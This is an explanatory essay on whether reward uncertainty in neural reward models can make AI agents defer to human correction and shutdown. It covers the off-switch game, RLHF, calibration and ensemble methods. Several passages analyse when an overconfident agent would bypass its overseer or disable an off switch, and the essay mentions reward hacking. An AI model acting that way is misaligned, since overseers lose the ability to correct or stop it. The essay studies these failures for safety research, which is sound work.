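# Reward uncertainty in trained neural agents, and whether it can support deference to humans

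## The off-switch argument and the terms it needs

An artificial agent has reward uncertainty when it assigns probabilities to several candidate reward functions instead of holding a single one. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or responses by how good they are for the people the agent serves. AI safety researchers took up the idea because of an argument that an agent unsure of what people want has something to gain from letting them correct it or switch it off. The argument concerns an idealised robot that already has a probability distribution over reward functions. Today's AI systems are neural networks, and the usual way of training them produces no such distribution, so a line of research has tried to supply one.

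### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the argument to a game between a robot and a human. The robot can take an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows whether U is good or bad but cannot write down her preferences in full, and the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which has a value of 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, so the two can conflict only because the robot is uncertain about U.

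A software agent told to free up space on a shared drive finds an old folder. With probability 0.8 the folder is junk and deleting it is worth +10. With probability 0.2 it is somebody's only copy and deleting it is worth −20. Deleting it at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off has a value of 0. If the agent instead proposes the deletion to an owner who knows what is in the folder, she allows it only if the folder is junk, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Deferring is therefore worth 4 more than the best the agent can do alone.

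In general, a rational human lets the action through exactly when U is positive. The proposal is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Alone, the robot can get max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This difference is never negative, and it is positive only if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Otherwise the human would make the same choice as the robot, so the human's choice adds nothing. If U is certain to be positive, the human never presses the switch and both terms equal E[U]. If U is certain to be negative, both terms are zero.

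A positive gain can still be tiny. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 4. Δ is about a third if the standard deviation is 4, but about seven millionths if it is 1. The theorem holds in both cases, but in the second, a few seconds of the owner's time would outweigh the incentive.

The human's decision also has to carry information about whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random, the value of proposing would be a weighted average of the values of acting and being off, which can't exceed the better of the two. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a human who picks the better option only with some probability. If the folder's owner errs at rate e, the proposal is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e, which beats immediate deletion as long as she errs less than one time in three. An agent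 that is certain the deletion is worth +4 has no such margin, so any chance of a mistake by the owner is a reason to bypass her. Bypassing the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Wängberg and colleagues stress that the game covers any situation in which an agent could leave a decision to a person, of which shutdown is the most dramatic case. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the conditions for the result. The agent's uncertainty must be calibrated (its probabilities must match how often the predicted outcomes occur), the human's interventions must be reasonably informative, and the agent must have no other way to get the same information. If it does have another way, it may prefer to disable the switch, get the information itself, and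 then decide.

An agent usually has no use for a distribution over rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall the standard result that if an agent cannot learn anything more about its reward, replacing the distribution with its average leaves its behaviour unchanged. Such an agent treats a folder worth 4 for certain the same as the 80/20 folder. The two differ only when the agent can consult somebody, and that difference disappears if training keeps only the average.

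### How a present-day system learns its objective

The established method for teaching a language model what people like is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements and use them to fit a reward model, a neural network that predicts the reward of a response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well on the reward model. The language model being adjusted is called the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions or writes text. Developers now combine this method with other training, notably reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

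The judgements are mostly comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to grade one of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, applied the method to a general assistant. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the judgements now usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

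To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y to another response y′ is

p = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log p over the dataset, where p is the predicted probability of the response the person chose. The network is usually a language model with a small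 extra layer that outputs a single number.

The policy is then trained to maximise the average score r(x, y), minus a penalty for drifting too far from the language model it started as. The penalty is needed because the score is only a proxy, and enough optimisation against a proxy produces bad responses that score well, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

So the pipeline yields one number per response and no distribution over what that number might be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) write in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that scalar reward models trained this way "provide no uncertainty". The formula uses two fixed scores to compute p, the probability that a person will pick one response over the other. p is 50% when people are evenly split, but it can also be 50% when the network has never encountered anything like either response, and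 the output doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The comparison data also do not fix a zero for the score, because only differences between scores enter the formula and adding 100 to every score changes nothing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how InstructGPT's developers chose a zero by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The off-switch game needs a meaningful zero because it depends on the sign of U, which is whether acting is better or worse than being off. The sign of a score learned from comparisons does not show this unless "do nothing" or "stop here" was among the options people compared.

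### Ignorance and randomness

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that can lead to a 50% prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the thing itself. The usual example is the toss of a fair coin, where no amount of study improves on 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The paper's example is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may also assign each meaning a 50% probability, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

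Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of an agent's uncertainty may not matter if the agent has to decide immediately. It matters when the agent can wait or gather information, as it can in the off-switch game. When OpenAI's contractors disagreed about which of two responses was better, much of the uncertainty was aleatoric. It reflected real differences between people, so asking one more contractor would only have added one more vote. A reward model trained on polite conversation has epistemic uncertainty when it must score a command that deletes files, and a human answer is valuable because it supplies information the model lacks. An agent that cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty will ask people needless questions about matters of taste or fail to ask about matters of fact.

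The textbook shorthand is that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that this is too simple, because some ignorance can be removed only with data from outside the setting where the system operates. For example, a thousand more comparisons of chat responses might not reduce uncertainty about the file-deleting case at all.

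### Calibration

A distribution is only useful to the off-switch argument if its probabilities are about right. A predictor is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *RewardUQ* (2026) defines calibration for reward models, where the event is that a person prefers one response to the other.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) calculates it by sorting predictions into bins by stated probability, measuring the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the cases. Here is an invented example with 200 comparisons, where the stated probability is the chance that the person picks the response the model scored higher.

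| Comparisons in bin | Average stated probability | How often the person agreed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.065. This average seems low even though, in the bin where the model is most confident, it is wrong five times as often as its probabilities imply. An agent relying on those probabilities would act in these cases without asking anyone. The maximum calibration error, which uses the worst bin instead of the average, is 0.20.

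A model that returned 0.65 for every one of these 200 comparisons would have an expected calibration error of zero, because people agreed with the higher score 65% of the time overall. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out this loophole. Such a model would not help choose which comparisons to ask people about. Expected calibration error on preferences also concerns p, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. For models that output a range for p, *RewardUQ* therefore adds separate measures of whether the true preference probability falls outside the range.

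### Three uses of the same uncertainty

Even if the agent has a good distribution over the value of deleting the folder, it can use that distribution in quite different ways. Papers on "uncertainty-aware" systems often switch between these uses without marking the change.

Conservatism means avoiding options whose reward is uncertain, without consulting anyone. Hahami and colleagues call it pessimism. One common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Deleting the folder has an average reward of 4 and a variance of 144, so a multiplier of 0.05 gives it a score of −3.2. The agent therefore leaves the folder alone without asking the owner, even though the folder is junk four times out of five.

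Querying means asking a person for information while keeping control of the decision. The agent asks the owner whether she needs the folder, weighs her answer, and then does what it calculates to be best. Christiano and colleagues used a form of querying during training, sending people the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most.

Deference means leaving the decision to the person. With a reliable owner, querying and deference lead to the same outcome. If she says no and the agent puts her error rate above one in three, the expected value of deletion is still positive, so a querying agent deletes the folder anyway, while a deferring agent does not. However, the off-switch argument gives an agent a reason to defer only when it puts her error rate below one in three. Above that, an agent acting purely on its own estimates would not have let her decide in the first place.

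An agent can also behave deferentially without reward uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) presents a model that includes the off-switch game as a special case. In the larger model, the agent learns when to ask based on the rewards it receives for acting and asking. It submits to oversight because of those rewards, not because it is uncertain about what the human wants. Asking permission is therefore weak evidence that a system has the kind of uncertainty the argument needs. A reward model with excellent uncertainty estimates is not enough either if developers use it only in training, because the finished policy ordinarily generates responses without using the reward model.

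Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. Their robot starts with a belief about U, whereas a neural network has to learn one from data and have it available when it makes a decision. Can a trained network's uncertainty about reward be good enough for the off-switch argument to apply?

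## What theory requires of a learned reward distribution

A network's learned belief about U, the value of its proposed action to the human, can fail to produce deference even if the network reports high uncertainty. Decision theory explains fairly precisely how this can happen.

### Uncertainty that a person can resolve

The proof that an agent with nothing more to learn about its reward can replace its distribution with the average is short. Write J(π, R) for the total reward that a policy π can expect if R is the correct reward function. The agent doesn't know R, so it ranks policies by the average of J(π, R) over its distribution. Total reward is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

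E_R[J(π, R)] = J(π, R̄)

where R̄ is the average reward function. Every policy gets the same score from the distribution as from R̄, and the best policy is therefore the same too.

The equation assumes that nothing the agent observes depends on which R is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch violates this assumption, because the human's decision to press it depends on what she wants. For an agent with the full distribution, asking the owner about the folder from the previous section is worth 8, because she agrees to the deletion only in the 80% of cases where the folder is junk. An agent that has kept only the average, 4, cannot connect her answer to the folder's contents. It treats her as 80% likely to agree whatever the folder contains, so it values asking at 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 it expects from deleting the folder at once.

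Uncertainty about the reward therefore has to reach the policy to produce deference. A developer might train five reward models, average their scores and train a policy on the result. In principle, that policy is the same as one trained on a single reward model that outputs the average. Subtracting a penalty when the models disagree does change the policy, but the score is still one number per response and gives the agent no reason to ask a human. For the uncertainty to reach the policy, the agent must either consult the distribution when it acts after training, or be trained on many candidate reward functions alongside a simulated person whose answers depend on which one is correct.

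The person also has to know the answer. If the owner inherited the folder from a colleague and doesn't know what is in it, the agent gains nothing by asking her, even if its 80/20 belief is calibrated.

### The size of the uncertainty

Suppose the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1, so the agent would act if left alone. If the human is reliable, then by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula, the value of deferring is the probability that the action is harmful times the average harm when it is harmful.

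| Standard deviation of the belief | Probability of harm | Average size of the harm | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.004 |

An agent that puts its standard deviation at 0.5 when it should be 2 underestimates both how likely harm is and how bad it would be. These two errors multiply, so its incentive to defer shrinks by a factor of about 93.

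Now suppose each consultation reduces the reward by 0.05. If the correct standard deviation is 2, a calibrated agent asks, and after that reduction it averages 0.346 more per decision than it would by acting alone. The overconfident agent calculates that asking would gain it only 0.004 before the reduction, so it acts without asking. Nearly a third of those actions do harm, when the agent expected about one in 44. An agent stops asking when its estimated standard deviation falls below about 0.85, so in this example it can understate its uncertainty by a little over half before it stops deferring.

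The opposite error, overestimating uncertainty, makes the agent ask too often. If the correct standard deviation is 0.5 and the agent puts it at 2, it asks every time, and the human approves about 98% of the requests. If each question reduces reward by 0.05, the net loss is only 0.046 per decision. But the agent would keep asking even if each question reduced reward by 0.39, over 90 times the value of the answer. A human who approves 98% of requests may also stop reading them, and then the approvals carry no information.

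Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The robot receives one noisy reading of the customer's preference, and the designer can make it more uncertain by telling it that the reading is less reliable than it is. The robot produced the most value on average when the standard deviation of its belief matched that of the correct posterior. If the designer widened the belief beyond that point, the robot had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that is too unsure of the customer's wishes also picks worse actions to propose.

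### Learning from a human who makes mistakes

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the agent learns its belief. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other player acts on it. Here the human's message is a set of comparisons between options. The agent uses them to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each option a mean value and a standard deviation instead of a single score. When the agent considers a new option, it can implement it, keep the status quo, or refer it to the human. The status quo is also an option with a learned value, so the agent can estimate whether the new option is better than doing nothing. The scores of an ordinary reward model often don't show this.

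The human is boundedly rational. She adds a random error, with standard deviation σ, to her valuation of each option, so she makes most of her mistakes between options that are nearly equal. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the agent's belief about how much better the new option is. If m is positive, the payoffs that Benavoli and colleagues derive imply that the gain from deferring is

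Δ = (s²/T) · φ(m/T) − m · (1 − Φ(m/T)), where T = √(s² + 2σ²)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The first part of the formula is the value of the information in her choice. The second part is m times the probability that she rejects the option, which would be the expected loss if her rejections were random.

A point prediction sets s to zero, which removes the information term and leaves only the loss. An agent with a point prediction therefore never defers to a human who can make mistakes, however rare they are. If the human is perfectly rational, the agent is indifferent between deferring and doing what it already considers best, so it won't defer if communicating reduces the reward at all.

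Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deferring to a fallible human. With m = 1 and σ = 1, the value of deferring is 0.258 if s is 2, but −0.087 if s is 1 and −0.199 if s is 0.5. The value is zero at s ≈ 1.3. An agent that should have s = 2 but reports s = 0.5 has an incentive to bypass the human, even with no penalty for consulting her.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who wants to keep the ability to switch an agent off should not count her messages to it as a burden, including her replies when it defers to her. But her time has value, and an agent that ignores this will interrupt her over trivial matters.

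They also ran 1,000 simulations. Each simulation drew a random utility function from a Gaussian process, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it with σ = 1, and calculated the best decision under four ways of learning from those comparisons. One kept only the most probable utility function. The other three computed a posterior with increasing accuracy, from a quick Gaussian approximation to a sampling method that works without it. The agent that kept only one utility function never deferred, while the three with a posterior all did, and their decisions differed little.

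The zero for the point estimate follows from the theorem, so it adds little evidence. The more useful finding is that a crude posterior led to nearly the same decisions as an accurate one. However, the test was favorable because the simulated preferences came from the type of model the agent was using to learn them, and Benavoli and colleagues themselves say an agent is unlikely to know the right prior in real applications. They label the point estimate "NN", for neural network, because an ordinary network also outputs a single value, but the experiment contains no neural network.

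How developers collect comparisons also affects the result. Annotators usually have to pick one of two responses, even if one is kinder, the other is more accurate, and they can't rank the two. In a follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that a person in this position looks error-prone to the agent, because she may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. In the formula above, that raises σ and lowers the value of deferring to her, even though the inconsistency comes from forcing her to choose. They propose models that accept incomparability as an answer.

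### Calibration on the actions the agent would choose

The probability of harm in these formulas is for the specific action the agent is about to propose. Standard calibration measures pool many cases, so they can hide an error in the probability for that action.

Suppose a shared drive holds 900 small folders and 100 large ones, and that 5% of the small folders and 55% of the large ones are somebody's only copy. That makes 45 + 55 = 100 only copies, or 10% of the 1,000 folders. An agent that assigns every folder a 10% probability of being an only copy has an expected calibration error of zero.

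The agent is meant to free up space, so it starts with the large folders. As before, deleting junk is worth +10, deleting an only copy is worth −20, and interrupting the owner is worth −3. The agent puts the probability of harm at 10%, so it values asking at 0.1 × 20 = 2. This is less than 3, so it doesn't ask, and it expects each deletion to be worth 7. But in the large folders the actual probability of harm is 55%, so a deletion is worth 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 20 = −6.5 on average, whereas asking first would have been worth 0.45 × 10 − 3 = 1.5. An agent can therefore have a perfect calibration score and still do damage from its first deletion.

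An agent that picks the highest-scoring option tends to pick options whose score is too high, so its choices are concentrated where the reward model overestimates reward. An ideal Bayesian posterior would stay calibrated under this selection, because its probabilities are already conditional on everything the agent knows, including whatever led it to choose the action. Average calibration is a much weaker property and doesn't guarantee this. To show that a learned distribution can support deference, researchers would have to measure calibration on the actions that an optimising policy proposes rather than on a random sample of responses.

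### What preference data cannot settle

More data would fix some of these errors, but others would remain even with infinite data because different reward functions can produce exactly the same data. This makes the reward function only partially identifiable. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what each kind of human feedback cannot determine about a reward function, by finding which changes to the function have no effect on the data.

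From error-free comparisons, the agent learns only the order of outcomes. Suppose a folder is junk with probability 0.99 and otherwise holds the only copy of its contents. Deleting junk is worth +10, leaving the folder alone is worth 0, and deleting an only copy is worth −20 under one reward function and −200 under another. Both functions rank the outcomes in the same order, but asking the owner before deleting raises expected reward by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 under the first and 0.01 × 200 = 2 under the second. If interrupting the owner reduces reward by 1, the agent should delete the folder without asking under the first function and ask under the second.

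Human error can help identify the reward function. If people make mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, they reverse their choices more often when options are similar in value, so the frequency of reversals shows how strong a preference is. Skalse and colleagues prove that infinitely many noisy comparisons, covering every possible fragment of behaviour, determine the reward function except for events that cannot happen in the training environment. They stress that the proof depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The result also offers little practical help with severe harms, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of 20 points produces only one reversal in about 485 million comparisons. No realistic dataset could distinguish that from a gap of 200 unless it also contained many outcomes of intermediate badness.

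Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because an agent does not need to know which of two reward functions is correct if the same behaviour is optimal under both. Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity in most kinds of feedback does not matter for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the feedback was collected. Error-free comparisons are an exception.

When the environment changes after training, the agent may face outcomes whose reward the training data does not constrain. Suppose every deletion in training went to a recycle bin, but the deployed agent can delete files permanently. Permanent deletion was impossible in training, so no number of comparisons between training outcomes can constrain its reward. The same is true of shutdown if no training episode included one.

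Learning from demonstrations can leave the reward even less determined. Suppose half of all deletions in training were recoverable, and a demonstrator's behaviour shows that deletion is worth 1 on average. A reward of +4 for recoverable deletions and −2 for permanent ones fits this, and so does −2 for recoverable and +4 for permanent. In a deployment where every deletion is permanent, deleting is bad under the first reward and good under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, the learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

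A good posterior has to keep such possibilities open. If R₁ and R₂ predict the data equally well, Bayes' rule gives

p(R₁ | data) / p(R₂ | data) = p(R₁) / p(R₂)

so the data leave their relative probability exactly where the prior put it. In a neural network, the prior is implicit in the architecture and the training procedure, and nobody chose it with permanent deletion in mind. A network may settle on one of the two functions for reasons unrelated to what people want, and several networks with the same tendencies may all settle on the same one. Their agreement would then look like confidence. The remedy is information from the new setting, such as the owner's answer about a permanent deletion, but an agent whose posterior has already collapsed has no reason to ask for it.

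### Ranked objectives instead of uncertainty

Because a reward distribution has to get so much right, a designer might prefer to make deference a goal in itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this to obtain corrigibility, meaning that the agent accepts correction and shutdown, with no uncertainty about human preferences. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores, which are, in order of priority, for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that the assistant never gives up a higher priority for a lower one.

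For example, suppose task values lie between −20 and 20 and the weights are 83 for deference, 43 for the off switch, 42 for truth, 41 for reversibility and 1 for the task. The deference score is +1 if the assistant waits and −1 if it acts without approval, so acting lowers its weighted total by 166 points. Acting can raise the total by at most 84 + 41 + 40 = 165 points through truth, reversibility and the task, and by nothing through the off switch, whose score is already at its maximum when the assistant waits. The assistant therefore waits, however valuable it estimates the action to be.

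This removes the weakest parts of the uncertainty argument. An assistant that is certain about the reward waits as readily as an uncertain one, and Nayebi notes that the result holds however error-prone the human is. The approach also avoids a problem that Garber and colleagues found in a version of the off-switch game where the human and the robot observe different things. In that version, giving the human more information can make an uncertain robot less willing to wait.

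The drawback is that the assistant waits every time, so the owner of 1,000 folders gets 1,000 requests and the toddler in the self-driving car gets an off switch. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so an agent can have either without the other. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that the human stops the assistant whenever her evidence favors stopping. This leaves all the judgement to her, whereas an agent with a good reward distribution could tell her which of the 1,000 requests deserve her attention.

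Ranked objectives don't avoid the difficulties of learning either. A developer would have to train networks to compute the scores, and according to the abstract, the guarantee survives if each is accurate to a small mean-squared error. The theorems themselves use a stricter condition, a bound on the largest error in the combined score over every possible history. As in the folder problem, a network can be accurate on average and badly wrong in the cases that matter.

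The two approaches can also be combined. Nayebi suggests, as future work, widening the gaps between the weights when epistemic uncertainty spikes. The follow-up by Benavoli and colleagues gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task and keeps uncertainty about preferences for everything else. In *The Oversight Game*, the agent instead learns from experience when to defer. In all three, an agent meant to leave people alone most of the time still needs some way to recognise when not to.

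## How neural networks are made to express uncertainty about reward

Bayes' rule turns a prior over a reward model's weights into a distribution over rewards. It reweights each possible setting of the weights by how well that setting predicts the recorded comparisons. A language model has billions of weights, so nobody can do this calculation exactly. Researchers instead train several networks and measure where they disagree, fit a bell curve around one trained network's weights, or train a network to output its own uncertainty.

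Most of these methods give two numbers for each response, a reward r and an uncertainty u. *RewardUQ* compares several methods by turning the two numbers into a range from r − βu to r + βu. Developers choose the multiplier β, which in the paper's experiments is 2 for dropout and for ensembles of small output heads, and 0.5 for a Bayesian linear layer. A method's u may therefore rank responses correctly by certainty without being a standard deviation that an agent could use directly in the off-switch formula.

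The off-switch argument needs epistemic uncertainty, and one model's preference probability p can't isolate it. Suppose two reward models both put the probability that a person prefers the first of two responses at 50%, while another two models put it at 5% and 95%. Both pairs average 50%, and in both cases the variance of the person's choice is 0.25. A standard decomposition, which *RewardUQ* sets out, separates the cases:

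variance of the choice = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p)

For the first pair, the terms are 0 and 0.25, so the uncertainty is all aleatoric. For the second pair, they are 0.2025 and 0.0475, so it is mostly epistemic. A narrow gap between two scores only means that p is near 50%, though some systems treat it as a sign of uncertainty. Calculating the first, epistemic term requires more than one candidate reward function.

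### Full ensembles

The simplest way to get several candidates is to train the same reward model several times with different random seeds. Some developers also resample the data, drawing a new dataset of the original size with replacement for each model, so each member of the ensemble learns from about 63% of the distinct comparisons. Developers store every member, score each response with all of them, and use the mean score as r and the standard deviation as u. Training on the comparisons makes the members agree about responses like those in the data. For unfamiliar responses, each member's score depends on random differences in training, so the scores vary more.

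An ensemble of five reward models needs five times the training, memory and computation of one. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that developers must keep all the members in memory while training the policy, which is impractical for large models. The same memory could hold one larger reward model, which would usually predict preferences better.

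The members of an ensemble are also far from independent. They normally start from the same pretrained language model and learn from the same annotators, so a new random seed changes little more than the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which ensembles were more effective when each member's language model was pretrained separately. Doing this repeats the stage of training that uses the most compute for every member.

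Errors that the members share don't show up in their disagreement. Suppose there are five members, and each one's error has a shared part with variance 0.9 and a private part with variance 0.1, so that any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The shared part moves all five scores together, so the standard deviation between members is about √0.1 = 0.32. Averaging the scores shrinks only the private part. The error of the average has variance 0.9 + 0.1/5 = 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.96, three times the standard deviation between members.

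In the previous section's example, an agent expected its action to be worth 1, and each consultation reduced reward by 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.96, the action has about a 15% chance of doing harm, so the agent should ask. With the ensemble's figure of 0.32, the estimated chance is below one in a thousand, so the agent acts without asking. Adding members hardly helps, because even with a thousand of them the disagreement is still 0.32 and the error of the average is still 0.95. Multiplying u by three would correct the estimate here, but only because the correlation is known. In practice the correlation may be higher for some kinds of response than for others, and developers can estimate it only where they have human judgements.

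Ensemble members can easily share errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) lists length, phrasing and style among the superficial cues that reward models overemphasise. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, every member learns to reward length. Resampling doesn't remove this bias because it is present throughout the dataset.

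### Centring the scores

Disagreement between ensemble members can also be meaningless, because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between a member's scores. All of a member's scores can be shifted by a constant, and that constant can differ from member to member. For example, three members might score deleting a folder and leaving it alone as follows.

| Member | Delete | Leave alone | Difference |
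|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| C | −7 | −9 | 2 |

All three predict that a person will choose deletion 88% of the time. The data can't distinguish between them, yet the standard deviation of their scores for deletion is 10.

*RewardUQ* deals with this by adding a penalty to the training loss, proportional to (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², where y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ is the one she rejected. The penalty is zero when the two scores add up to zero, so it pulls all three members towards scores of 1 and −1, where they agree. According to the paper, this step is crucial but practitioners often overlook it.

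Centring makes the members' scores comparable, but it does not set zero to the value of doing nothing, as the off-switch game requires. The penalty pulls the average score of every pair towards zero, even when both actions are harmful. An agent could instead take each member's score for an action and subtract that member's score for a fixed alternative, such as leaving the folder alone. This removes the constant exactly and gives an estimate of U, the value of acting compared with doing nothing. In the table, every member's estimate of U is 2. If no training comparison included doing nothing, the members have no common evidence about U, and their estimates would differ in a good ensemble.

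### Smaller ensembles on one language model

Developers can save memory by having the members of an ensemble share most of the network and repeating only a small part. A reward model consists of a language model, which turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called features, and an output head, which turns the features into a score. A linear head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Ahmed and colleagues attach three linear heads to one language model and train the whole network together. They use the lowest of the three scores as the reward, which is a form of conservatism. One pass through the training data was enough for this model, whereas they trained each member of a full ensemble for three passes.

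A two-feature example shows what such heads can and cannot learn. Let the first feature be the space an action frees, in gigabytes, and let the second be 1 if the action deletes something permanently and 0 otherwise. Leaving the folder alone is (0, 0). Suppose the training data consist of 99 comparisons, each between a permanent deletion that frees 2 gigabytes, (2, 1), and one that frees 1 gigabyte, (1, 1). These comparisons provide information about the weight on space but none about the weight on permanence, because both options are always permanent.

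If the features are frozen, linear heads trained from different seeds move towards the same solution on anything the data determine, because the training problem has a single best solution. The heads can differ only in their weight on permanence, which the data don't determine. An ordinary penalty on large weights removes that difference too by shrinking the weight to zero in every head, so permanence no longer affects any head's reward estimate.

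One remedy is to penalise each head for moving away from its own random starting weights instead of from zero. The heads still converge on a weight for space, but each keeps its starting weight on permanence, so their disagreement correctly reflects the lack of information about permanence in the data. *RewardUQ* tries several strengths of this penalty on an ensemble of 20 heads, each a small network with two layers of 128 units. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) uses a similar design on a frozen language model. It treats the heads as samples from the posterior and draws a reward function by picking a head at random.

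A second approach slightly changes the language model itself, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For each large weight matrix W, training keeps W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 16 together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. An ensemble stores one language model and several sets of corrections, called adapters. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) describes the method for networks that use self-attention, as language models do. *RewardUQ* adapts it to reward models, using eight adapters of rank 16.

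The adapters take little storage, but running them takes much more computation than running a single adapter. Each one changes the calculation throughout the language model, so five adapters need five runs of the model for every response. The trained adapters also tend to be similar. B starts at zero, so before training every adapter leaves the language model unchanged. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that random initialization alone did not give satisfactory uncertainty estimates, and they suspected that the adapters were not diverse enough.

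One remedy is to add a training term that pushes the members' A matrices apart. The term raises the nuclear norm of all the members' matrices stacked together, which is the sum of the stack's singular values, relative to the stack's overall size. If two members each have the single row (1, 0), the ratio is 1. If their rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is about 1.41. This ensures that the members have different weights, but they can still make the same error, such as rewarding length. The amount of disagreement also depends partly on how strong the developer makes the term.

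### Dropout

Monte Carlo dropout gets many predictions from one trained network. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal numbers to zero at each training step, and developers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, score the same response several times with different random selections, and use the standard deviation of the scores as u.

The version of dropout in *RewardUQ* uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The implied reward of a response y to a prompt x is proportional to log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π is the trained policy and π₀ is the model it started from, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. A response therefore has a high reward if training made it much more likely. Dropout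 is applied just before the last layer, with 20 random selections, so the rest of the language model needs to run only once and the last layer 20 times.

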